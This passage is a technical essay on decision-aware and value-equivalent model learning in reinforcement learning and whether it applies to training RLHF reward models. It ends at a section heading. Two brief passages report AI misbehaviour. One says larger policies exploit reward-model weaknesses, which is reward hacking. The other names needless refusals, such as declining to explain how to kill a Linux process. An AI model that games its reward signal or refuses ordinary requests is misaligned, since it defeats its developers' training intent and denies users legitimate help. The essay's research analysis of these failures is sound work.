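# Decision-aware and value-equivalent learning as a template for training reward models

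## Reward models, learned world models and the mismatch they share

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions by trying them and collecting reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Practice wears out robots, and paying people to grade every answer a chatbot produces during training would be too expensive, so engineers often train a second system as a stand-in. In robotics and game-playing, this is commonly a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen after each action. For language models, it is a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

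Engineers usually train reward models and learned world models to predict accurately, then use them to improve the choices of the system that acts. Control researchers found that a more accurate model does not always lead to better choices, so they developed methods, called decision-aware learning, that train the model to improve those choices. Reward models have a similar problem. Training language models with reward models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an introductory textbook, traces the practice back to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

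### Learning a model of the environment

Lambert explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's temperature, the *action* is to switch the heater on or off, and the *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance from 70°F. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount:

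$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal is a policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms get there by estimating values. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent starts with action $a$. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, write the relation between them as the Bellman equations:

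$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V(s')\right],\qquad V(s)=\max_{a}Q(s,a)$$

$M$ stands for the environment's true transition probabilities and $s'$ for the next state. A *Bellman update* puts the current estimates of $V$, which may be poor, into the right-hand side and takes the result as the new estimate. If the room is at 68°F, switching the heater on will bring it to 70°F, the current estimate for 70°F is −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then the updated value of switching it on is −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9. To evaluate a particular policy rather than search for the best one, the algorithm replaces the maximum in the formula above with an average over that policy's actions.

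The expectation over next states is where a model comes in. Model-free methods estimate it from real experience. Model-based methods learn a *dynamics model* $\hat M$, a predictor of the next state given the current state and action, and draw much of their experience from that. The algorithm goes round a loop: act in the environment and record what happens, refit the model, improve the policy, act again. The attraction is that the policy needs less real experience. The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood on the recorded transitions $\mathcal D$:

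$$\max_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\right]$$

The model scores well if it gave high probability to the next states that occurred. The formula includes neither the reward nor the policy.

The simulation lemma, a standard result, gives a reasonable argument for leaving them out. It limits how far a policy's return inside the model can differ from its return in the real environment. In the version Wei and colleagues quote, the limit is the sum of two terms. One grows with the square root of the model's prediction error, and the other with the square root of how far the policy has moved from the one that gathered the data. So a sufficiently accurate model is safe to use for policies close to that one. But in complicated environments the error may never shrink to zero, even with unlimited data, because the model class is too small or has the wrong form.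 Keeping the new policy close to the old one also conflicts with the goal of improving on it quickly. Finally, both terms carry a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so even a small prediction error guarantees little over long horizons.

### Learning a model of preferences

A language model responds to a *prompt* $x$ with an *output* $y$. The policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives output $y$ in response to $x$. A *preference pair* is two outputs to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a judge preferred. We write $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The judge was originally a person but is now often another language model.

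A reward model $r_\theta(x,y)$ turns a prompt and an output into a single score. Engineers commonly build one by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that reads its final internal state and produces a number. To train it they need some link between scores and preferences, and the standard link is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. As Lambert shows, writing each strength as $p_i=e^{r_i}$ turns this into a function of the score difference alone:

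$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Maximum likelihood then gives the *Bradley–Terry loss*:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

If the chosen output scores one point higher than the rejected one, the reward model assigns the label a probability of 73%, and the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The formula again doesn't include the policy that will later train against these scores, though an earlier version of that policy may have written some of the outputs in the dataset.

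Then comes the policy. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, and maximises the *KL-regularised objective*:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

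The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference by averaging, over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further to increase the score. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a theoretical paper from 2026, credits the penalty with stabilising training and preventing over-optimisation. The objective's exact solution multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a one-point error in the difference between two scores therefore shifts the odds between those outputs by a factor of about 22,000. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but it gives some idea of how strongly the scores affect the policy.

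A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one could treat every token as an action. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) formulates the problem that way, then explains why RLHF in practice does not. The reward model scores only the finished output. The model takes no further action on that prompt, and the next prompt comes from a dataset, regardless of what the model just wrote. The whole output therefore counts as one action that ends the episode, with no discounting. This is called a *contextual bandit*, a problem with one situation, one choice and one payoff. Because there is no next state, the Bellman update has no next-state term, and the value of an output is just its reward. Long conversations and agents that use tools over many steps fit this description less well.

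In the standard account of model-based control, the designer supplies the reward and learns the transitions. RLHF nearly reverses this, since the transitions are trivial and the designer learns the reward.

| | Model-based control | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-in | Dynamics model | Reward model |
| Training data | Recorded transitions | Labelled pairs of outputs |
| Training loss | Negative log-likelihood of the next state | Negative log-likelihood of the preference label |
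| One episode | Many actions in sequence | One prompt, one output |
| Purpose of the stand-in | A policy with high return | A policy with good outputs |

### Reward models in 2026

Around the release of ChatGPT, the accepted recipe was instruction tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, then training a reward model on preference pairs from roughly 100,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning against that model. Lambert describes how this has since grown into many rounds of training that use both learned rewards and automatic checks. In mathematics and programming, a *verifier* can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. For open-ended work, some developers use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as breaking quality into explicit criteria, which a language-model judge assesses and combines into one reward.

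Developers mix these freely. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a language model trained with a combination of fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and generative reward models, which are language models that write their evaluation as text. In the developers' experience, rules are precise but cover little, scoring models give a steady signal but are easier for a policy to game, and generative models are harder to game but noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), another model report, describes using verifiers for checkable tasks. For other tasks, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the developers convert its confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate. They train it with much the same loss as an ordinary reward model, so the 1952 formula remains in use even with written judgements.

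So far, verifiers cannot replace learned rewards outside the domains they can check. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that policies trained on verified answers stayed far behind those trained with a reward model when tested on open-ended tasks. On the checkable benchmarks, a policy trained with a chat reward model kept up with the policies trained on verified answers, even though that reward model never saw a reference answer. The quality of the reward model remains just as pressing as AI gets stronger. NVIDIA's June 2026 report on the Nemotron 3 Ultra model describes larger and more capable policies as increasingly prone to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, especially when the reward model is smaller than the policy. NVIDIA found that generative judges reduce the problem but leave substantial failures, and its engineers responded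 by building a generative reward model on Ultra itself.

### Objective mismatch

*Objective mismatch* means training a component on one objective and judging its use by another. Wei and colleagues credit the term to a 2020 paper by Lambert and colleagues, who found that a dynamics model's predictive accuracy often did not correlate with the return of the policy that used it.

In the thermostat example, suppose most of the recorded data come from a cold house, between 40°F and 50°F, and the model is too simple to fit every temperature well. Maximum likelihood will favour accuracy in the cold range, where most of the data are. But the right action at 45°F is obvious, while deciding whether to switch off at 69°F takes more care. A model that was accurate near 70°F would make a better thermostat, even if its average score were worse. Errors also accumulate when a model trained to predict one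 step ahead simulates a long episode, because it has to run on its own predictions. A policy that maximises return in the simulation may end up relying on those errors. Wei and colleagues compare this with automated vehicles, whose makers typically develop the system that forecasts other traffic separately from the one that steers. Each system can pass its own tests, yet the two can still fail when combined.

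According to the survey, learning from one-step transitions is optimal in Bayesian theory if the policy fully accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the model, so the mismatch is not an argument against accuracy itself. That calculation is generally intractable. In practice, the problem arises because the policy treats an imperfect model as the truth, and better models have not eliminated it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) finds the same mismatch in the current practice of grading learned simulators for robots by the visual quality of the video they generate.

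Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers with remedies into four families:

- Distribution correction reweights training data to allow for the fact that it came from the learned model, or from an outdated policy.
- Control-as-inference derives the objectives of both model and policy from a single probabilistic problem.
- Value equivalence, the largest family, looks for models that agree with the real environment about values, whether or not they agree about everything else.
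- Differentiable planning makes the whole planning procedure something one can differentiate, so that the final objective can train the model directly.

### The same problem in preference learning

Lambert and Calandra argue that RLHF has inherited the mismatch and made it more complicated. In control, developers have to align two parts, the dynamics model and the policy. In RLHF they have to align three: the reward model, the policy's training, and the separate tests used to judge the finished chatbot (benchmarks, human comparisons, language-model judges). For any pair of these, developers may wrongly assume that improving one improves the other.

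The mismatch between reward model and policy directly parallels the one in control. The reward model learns to match labels on a fixed dataset, and the policy then searches for whatever scores highest. Engineers tend to look for stable training runs with steadily rising reward, and to treat the rise as improvement. Lambert and Calandra object that a reward that is easy to increase is not necessarily a good one, because its quality depends on whether it correlates with the later evaluation.

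Reward models are usually judged by their agreement with held-out labels, which in the cited work typically peaked at 60–75%. Nobody knew how much of the shortfall came from disagreement among labellers and how much from error in the model. Agreement on those pairs also doesn't establish that the scores suit what users want from the final policy. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy on benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy". *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives this some support. In one of its experiments, the most accurate judge was not the best one to train a policy against.

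They consider the remaining link, between policy and evaluation, the smallest source of mismatch but the easiest place to see it, by plotting evaluation results against reward during training.

*The Alignment Ceiling* lists verbosity, hedging and needless refusals as symptoms of the mismatch, including a Llama 2 chat model that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process. These are real failures, but mismatch is less clearly the cause than it is in control. The labellers may have favoured refusals, in which case even a perfect model of their preferences would have led to the same behaviour. The labels may instead have been fine and the reward model may have generalised badly from them, or the policy may have been over-optimised against a small error in the reward model. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and has no experiment that separates these explanations. Training the reward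 model differently could fix only some of these causes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) already ties the reward model and the policy together. It uses the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective to train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Lambert and Calandra acknowledge that this reduces the mismatch between the two, but it doesn't change the choice of preference data or the evaluation, and it makes each element harder to study on its own.

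When developers keep a separate reward model, it plays roughly the same role for the policy as a dynamics model does in control, except that the environment provides no true reward to check it against. Can the remedies from control be reused to train the reward model?

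## What theory guarantees for models trained for the decision

The theoretical case for training a model to predict accurately rests on the simulation lemma. Written out, the version that Wei and colleagues quote is:

$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)\right|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}\;+\;\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

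Here $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ and $J_M(\pi)$ are the returns of policy $\pi$ in the model and in the environment, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward available in one step. The term $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ is the model's average KL divergence from the true transitions on the recorded data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest divergence in any state between $\pi$ and the policy that collected the data.

The first term comes from the error in the expected value of the next state when the model is used for one step. This error is at most the largest possible value times the total variation distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of twice the KL divergence, which maximum likelihood minimises. Values can reach $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and summing the errors over successive steps contributes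 another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so the error can't exceed 200. For a model with a KL divergence of 0.01, the first term of the lemma's bound is already about 1,400, so the bound is useless. Even if the policy hasn't changed, guaranteeing an error below 1 would require a divergence of about five billionths, which a model class that is too small can't reach.

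The second term comes from the change in policy, and fitting the model better does not reduce it. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand, 2020) expresses a similar dependence as the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the new policy visits a state to how often that state occurs in the data. If the new policy reaches a state that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and the result guarantees nothing.

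The first term is also looser than it needs to be. Total variation covers the worst-case function of the next state, but a planner averages only its own value estimates. Confusing two states with equal value estimates therefore does no harm.

### A wrong model with exact values

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example that one can work by hand. A robot moves between a dock and two side rooms, and earns 1 point whenever a step ends at the dock. From either room, every action takes it back to the dock. At the dock it has two actions. Action $a$ keeps it there with probability 0.6 and otherwise sends it to the left room. Action $b$ keeps it there with probability 0.4, sends it to the left room with probability 0.2, and sends it to the right room with probability 0.4.

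The two rooms have identical futures, so it makes no difference which one the robot enters. If $p$ is the probability of staying at the dock, then

$$V(\text{dock})=p\,\big(1+\gamma V(\text{dock})\big)+(1-p)\,\gamma\,\big(1+\gamma V(\text{dock})\big)$$

The robot either earns its point now or spends a step in a room and earns it one step later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing $a$ is worth 7.06 and always choosing $b$ is worth 6.10.

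Suppose a model is correct except that $a$ leads to the right room instead of the left. Its KL divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs 40% of the time, so the simulation lemma's bound is also infinite. Yet every policy has exactly its true value in this model.

Limited capacity makes the difference matter. Suppose the model has a single adjustable number for each action, the probability of the left room, and has to split the remainder equally between the dock and the right room. This class can represent $b$ perfectly but not $a$:

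| Model of action $a$ | Dock | Left room | Right room | Value of always choosing $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.06 |
| Rooms swapped | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.06 |
| Restricted class, maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.71 |
| Restricted class, fitted to values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.55 |

The maximum-likelihood fit gets the left room exactly right but halves the probability of staying. A planner using it would choose $b$, since 6.10 is greater than 5.71, and lose 0.95 of return. The fit to values brings $p$ as close to 0.6 as the class allows. It still undervalues $a$, but the planner chooses correctly.

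### Correcting the data, or treating control as inference

The four families in the survey by Wei and colleagues change different parts of this argument. Distribution correction keeps the likelihood loss and deals with the shifting policy, usually by weighting the data:

$$\max_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\left[w(s,a)\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\right],\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}$$

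Here $d^{\pi}$ is how often the current policy visits a state and takes an action there, and $d^{\pi_b}$ is the same frequency for the policy that gathered the data. Yang and colleagues (2022) derived such weights from a lower bound on the true return. The same bound also penalizes the policy for going where the model's transitions differ detectably from real ones.

These weights help when a model has to trade accuracy in one state against accuracy in another, as in the thermostat example. They don't help in the robot example, because all of the restricted model's error comes from one action in one state, and the weight there multiplies every outcome equally. Some members of the family also weight by the return that followed or by the next state, which avoids this limit.

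Control-as-inference starts from a probabilistic question: if behaviour turned out to be optimal, which actions and transitions probably led to it? The designer defines an "optimality" event that becomes more likely as reward rises, then chooses the model and the policy together to maximise a bound on that event's probability. In the version by Chow and colleagues (2020), the best model has the form

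$$\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;M(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$$

This model is deliberately optimistic. If two next states are equally likely in reality and one is worth a point more, the model gives the better one a probability of 73%. Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) objected that the model's objective is an upper bound on the quantity of interest, so raising it need not raise the return. They redefined the event in terms of whole trajectories and obtained a lower bound on the true return. The same concern applies beyond this family of methods. Training the model and policy on a single shared objective removes the mismatch in theory, but it helps only if that objective bounds the return from below.

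### Value-aware model learning

The value-equivalence family changes the loss itself. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) proposed value-aware model learning (VAML), which compares the model and the environment only through the expected value of the next state:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\;\max_{V\in\mathcal V}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]\,\Big|^2$$

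The loss takes the maximum over a chosen set $\mathcal V$ because the right value function is unknown during training. If $\mathcal V$ contains every bounded function, the maximum is the total variation distance, squared and rescaled, so the method improves on controlling that distance directly only when $\mathcal V$ is narrower. If $\mathcal V$ contains only functions that value the two rooms equally, for example, the model with swapped rooms has zero loss. Asadi and colleagues (2018) showed that in an intermediate case, where $\mathcal V$ contains the functions that change no faster than a fixed rate, the loss amounts to the Wasserstein distance. That distance depends on how far the model misplaces the next state as well as how often.

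Finding the worst function at every step is a hard optimisation problem. Farahmand's iterative version (2018) avoids it by using the planner's latest estimate, $V_k$:

$$\hat M_{k+1}\in\arg\min_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{M}[V_k(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}[V_k(s')]\,\Big|^2$$

If this loss reaches zero everywhere, a Bellman update of $V_k$ gives the same result in the model as in the environment, because both updates use the same reward and, by assumption, the same expected next value. The update produces $V_{k+1}$, and the model then has to match the environment's expected next value under that function instead.

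Both versions come with bounds on the error from using finite data. Ayoub and colleagues (2020) also combined the iterative loss with an optimistic planner and bounded the resulting algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses while learning. A practical weakness of the iterative loss is that it evaluates $V_k$ at states the model predicts, which may be nothing like the states on which $V_k$ was fitted. Voelcker and colleagues (2022) suggested that this can send the optimisation in bad directions, and they replaced $V_k$ with a linear approximation around the recorded next state. The resulting loss is close to an ordinary prediction error, but it weights each feature by how steeply the value changes with it.

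### Value equivalence for chosen policies and functions

VAML asks how far a model is from being right about values. Grimm and colleagues asked which models are exactly right, and how many of them there are. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state, write the Bellman update as

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;s'\sim M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\right]$$

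and write $\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi$ for the same update with the model's reward and transitions. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\hat{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V$$

Each combination of a policy and a function adds equations that the model must satisfy, so enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can only rule out models. The true model satisfies all of these equations. When the sets contain all policies and all functions, it is the only model that does, and a model class that lacks it has no admissible model. Value equivalence therefore covers a range of requirements, the strictest of which is ordinary accuracy.

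Many of those equations are redundant. Expectations are linear, so a model that is right for two functions is right for every weighted sum of them. If the agent's value estimates are always weighted sums of $d$ fixed features, a model that is right for those features is indistinguishable from a perfect one to that agent. Similarly, a model that is right for each policy that always chooses the same action is right for every policy.

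Counting dimensions shows how fast the set shrinks. With known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the set of admissible transition tables has dimension at most

$$|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big)$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Take a small game with 250 states and three actions. A full transition table has 186,750 free numbers. If the model has to be right for all three actions but only 50 functions, at most 150,000 remain free, and each further function lowers the limit by 750. The limit reaches zero at 250 functions, when the model has to be perfect.

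Grimm and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood can miss an exactly equivalent model even when the class contains one. In the robot's restricted class, if action $a$ kept the robot at the dock with probability 0.5 or less, some setting of the one adjustable number would match that probability and give perfect values, but maximum likelihood would still match the left room instead.

Suppose that $\mathcal V$ is closed under updates, meaning that updating any function in $\mathcal V$ under any policy gives another function in $\mathcal V$. If planning starts from a function in this set, then any model that is equivalent for all policies and for $\mathcal V$ leads to the same solution as the true environment. The functions that value both rooms equally form a closed set. In a large problem, the designer will rarely know such a set in advance. The set of all functions is always closed,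 but a model that is equivalent for that set must be perfect.

### Proper value equivalence

Suppose the robot's planner starts from a poor guess that values the left room at 5 and everything else at 0. In the environment, one update for action $a$ gives the dock a value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 2.4. In the model with swapped rooms, the same update gives 0.6, so the two models aren't value equivalent for this value function. But if the planner keeps updating, both sequences of values converge to 7.06, so requiring agreement after a single update rules out a harmless model.

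Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require agreement only after $k$ updates, and let $k$ go to infinity. The starting function then drops out, because repeated updates for a policy converge to that policy's value from any start. The condition becomes

$$\hat v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

where $v_\pi$ is the true value function of $\pi$ and $\hat v_\pi$ is its value function in the model. The designer no longer has to pick any functions. The set of admissible models also no longer shrinks to a single point when $\Pi$ contains every policy. If part of the state never affects the value of any policy, like the background of an image, the model can give it any dynamics at all.

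A model that is properly equivalent for all policies is enough for optimal planning, because every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, so the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues showed that it is sufficient to cover the deterministic policies, which choose one action in each state, and that this can admit more models. They also showed that the requirement cannot be weakened further without more information, because if a deterministic policy is left out and it is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and planning will miss it.

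This is the strongest guarantee in the family, but its requirements are hard to meet. The model must match the value of every deterministic policy, and the 250-state game has $3^{250}$ of them, roughly $10^{119}$. Using one policy per action no longer works, because each policy now has its own value function. The guarantee also requires exact equality. Grimm and colleagues left approximate equivalence and smaller sets of policies to future work.

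Grimm and colleagues' analysis of MuZero shows how far practice is from those conditions. MuZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and Atari games with a model of its own internal states, which need not resemble the board or screen. Its training loss compares the values and rewards the model predicts for each of several steps ahead with targets from real play. MuZero represents these values and rewards as categories and trains them with a cross-entropy loss, but to simplify the analysis, Grimm and colleagues studied a variant that uses single numbers and squared differences. Under a smoothness assumption, the squared error in proper value equivalence for the policy gathering the data is at most a constant multiple of this variant's expected loss. Reducing the loss therefore limits the error in only that policy's values, while the theorem about optimal planning requires proper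 value equivalence for all deterministic policies.

Exact equivalence also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although a planner is more likely to act on overestimates. Vemula and colleagues (2023) break down the difference in true return between a new policy and the old one into terms in which the sign of the model's error matters. Their method, which Wei and colleagues place in the same family, trains the model to be optimistic on recorded data and pessimistic on the trajectories the new policy generates in the model.

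### Matching gradients and differentiating through the planner

Some algorithms never choose actions by comparing values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\phi$ in the direction that raises return:

$$\nabla_\phi J(\pi_\phi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)\;Q^{\pi_\phi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the discounted distribution of the states the policy will visit. A model for such a method only has to get this gradient right. Abachi and colleagues call their approach policy-aware model learning (PAML), and train the model to minimise

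$$\left\|\nabla_\phi J(\pi_\phi)-\nabla_\phi\hat J(\pi_\phi)\right\|_2$$

where $\hat J$ takes its states from the model but keeps a $Q$ estimated from real transitions. The robot's swapped rooms pass this test too. Every action in a room has the same value, so the rooms contribute nothing to the gradient, and the model is right about how often the robot is at the dock.

Abachi and colleagues proved that the gradient error is at most the model's total variation error times a constant and a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. An accurate model therefore gives an accurate gradient, which supports using maximum likelihood as much as PAML. The argument for directly matching gradients relies on their convergence theorems, which link a smaller gradient error to a better final policy, relative to the best one in the policy class. The PAML loss is also defined for one policy at a time. Under certain conditions,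 the error for a new policy grows no faster than the distance its parameters have moved, so the model needs regular refitting but remains usable after small policy changes.

Differentiable planning, the last of the four families, is more direct. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, pose model learning as a bilevel problem, in which an outer optimisation chooses the model by the result of an inner one. They call the method *optimal model design*:

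$$\max_{\theta,\,Q}\;J(\pi_Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q=B^{\theta}Q$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters and $B^\theta$ is the Bellman update inside the model. The constraint requires $Q$ to be the solution a planner would reach with this model. $\pi_Q$ is the policy that favours actions with high $Q$, and $J$ is its return in the real environment. Because a maximum over actions isn't differentiable everywhere, a smooth version replaces it.

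To improve the model, one needs to know how a small change in $\theta$ would affect the final return, and the chain rule splits this into steps:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi}\cdot\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Q}\cdot\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\theta}$$

The policy-gradient formula supplies the first factor, and the second is routine. The third looks expensive, because $Q$ is the end point of many rounds of planning. The implicit function theorem provides a shortcut. Writing the constraint as $f(\theta,Q)=Q-B^\theta Q=0$,

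$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}$$

This depends only on the solution itself, so the planner can reach it by any route.

In the limit of no smoothing, any model whose Bellman update agrees with the environment's on the optimal value function $Q^*$ solves the problem. This is value equivalence with only one function in the set, so Nikishin and colleagues' method constrains the model much less than the general definition does. In a two-state example, it learned deterministic transitions for an environment with random ones, and the optimal values were the same.

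They also compared two bounds on the error in $Q^*$, the first for a maximum-likelihood model and the second for one from optimal model design:

$$\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_p\,r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ are the largest errors in reward and transitions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between a Bellman update in the model and one in the environment, measured at the model's own solution. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a transition error $\epsilon_p$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 49.5 even if the reward model is perfect, while a Bellman error $\epsilon$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.

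The comparison makes the second method look somewhat better than it is, because the two errors are different quantities. If values span their whole range, a transition error of 0.01 can cause a Bellman error of about 0.5, and then the bounds agree. The second bound also holds however the model was trained, so it applies to a maximum-likelihood model too. There is still a good argument for the method, because the Bellman error determines the damage, and a model with limited capacity can often keep it small even when its transition error is large. This doesn't show that training will find such a model. For neural networks, Nikishin and colleagues replaced the matrix inverse in the formula with the identity matrix and solved the inner problem only approximately. They saw no benefit from using the real inverse, and acknowledged a gap between the theorem's assumptions and its use in practice.

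### When the loss has the wrong minimum

The results so far concern expectations, but training algorithms work with samples. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the sampled losses are *calibrated*, meaning that any model that minimises the sampled loss perfectly also minimises the loss it stands in for. They treated iterative VAML and MuZero's loss as members of one family, and proved that the sampled versions are uncalibrated for stochastic models, which draw their predicted next state at random.

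The trouble comes from squaring a difference that contains a random draw from the model. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the model,

$$\text{expected sampled loss}\;=\;\text{iterative VAML loss}\;+\;\mathrm{Var}_{\hat M}\big(V(\hat s)\big)$$

where $\hat s$ is the next state drawn from the model. The extra term rewards a model for being less random than the world. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so that the right average is 6. Let the model assign probability $q$ to the better state. The expected squared difference between one draw from the model and one from the environment is $60-20q$. The true model, with $q=0.6$, scores 48, but a model that always predicts the better state scores 40 and wins. More data would not help. Averaging several draws from the model does help, because it divides the variance by their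 number, but the bias never quite disappears: two draws give $q=0.7$, and ten give 0.61.

The algorithm can fix this problem by estimating the variance from two or more model samples and subtracting it from the loss. It can do this because the variance comes from the model, which it can sample as often as needed. Voelcker and colleagues proved that the corrected loss is calibrated.

MuZero's loss has a second problem because it also trains the value function. It moves the value of a state drawn from the model towards a target computed from a state drawn independently from the environment. Even with a perfect model, both next states in the example receive targets that average 6, so both end up with a value of 6 instead of 10 and 0. Correcting for variance makes the average right but doesn't determine the individual values, which a planner needs to choose between states. Voelcker and colleagues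 recommend the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary value-learning loss for the values.

These failures don't affect the original MuZero, whose model is deterministic. A deterministic model can be enough for a random environment because it only has to predict some state with the right value, which in the example is a state worth 6. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, for a given value function and looking one step ahead, such a prediction always exists if the state space is connected and compact and the transitions, the value function and the model's encoding of states are all continuous. If there are only a few separate states, there may be none worth 6. The correction also matters for models that are random by construction, such as a pretrained language model used to simulate an environment.

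The theorem shows only that a suitable deterministic model exists, and common practice can lead training to a different one. Many recent systems add a second loss that trains the model to predict the encoding of the next state, which stabilises learning before the value estimates are accurate. In a random environment, the best prediction under that loss is the average encoding. The value of the average encoding equals the average value only if the value function is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant. Voelcker and colleagues warn that such an encoding can be hard to learn.

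## What experiments in control and games found

If a model class contains the true dynamics, maximum likelihood will find them given enough data, and a decision-aware loss adds little. The theory predicts that a decision-aware loss helps when the model can't get everything right. Researchers have therefore compared the two kinds of training on simulated tasks while shrinking the model or adding irrelevant information to its inputs.

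### How well likelihood predicts return

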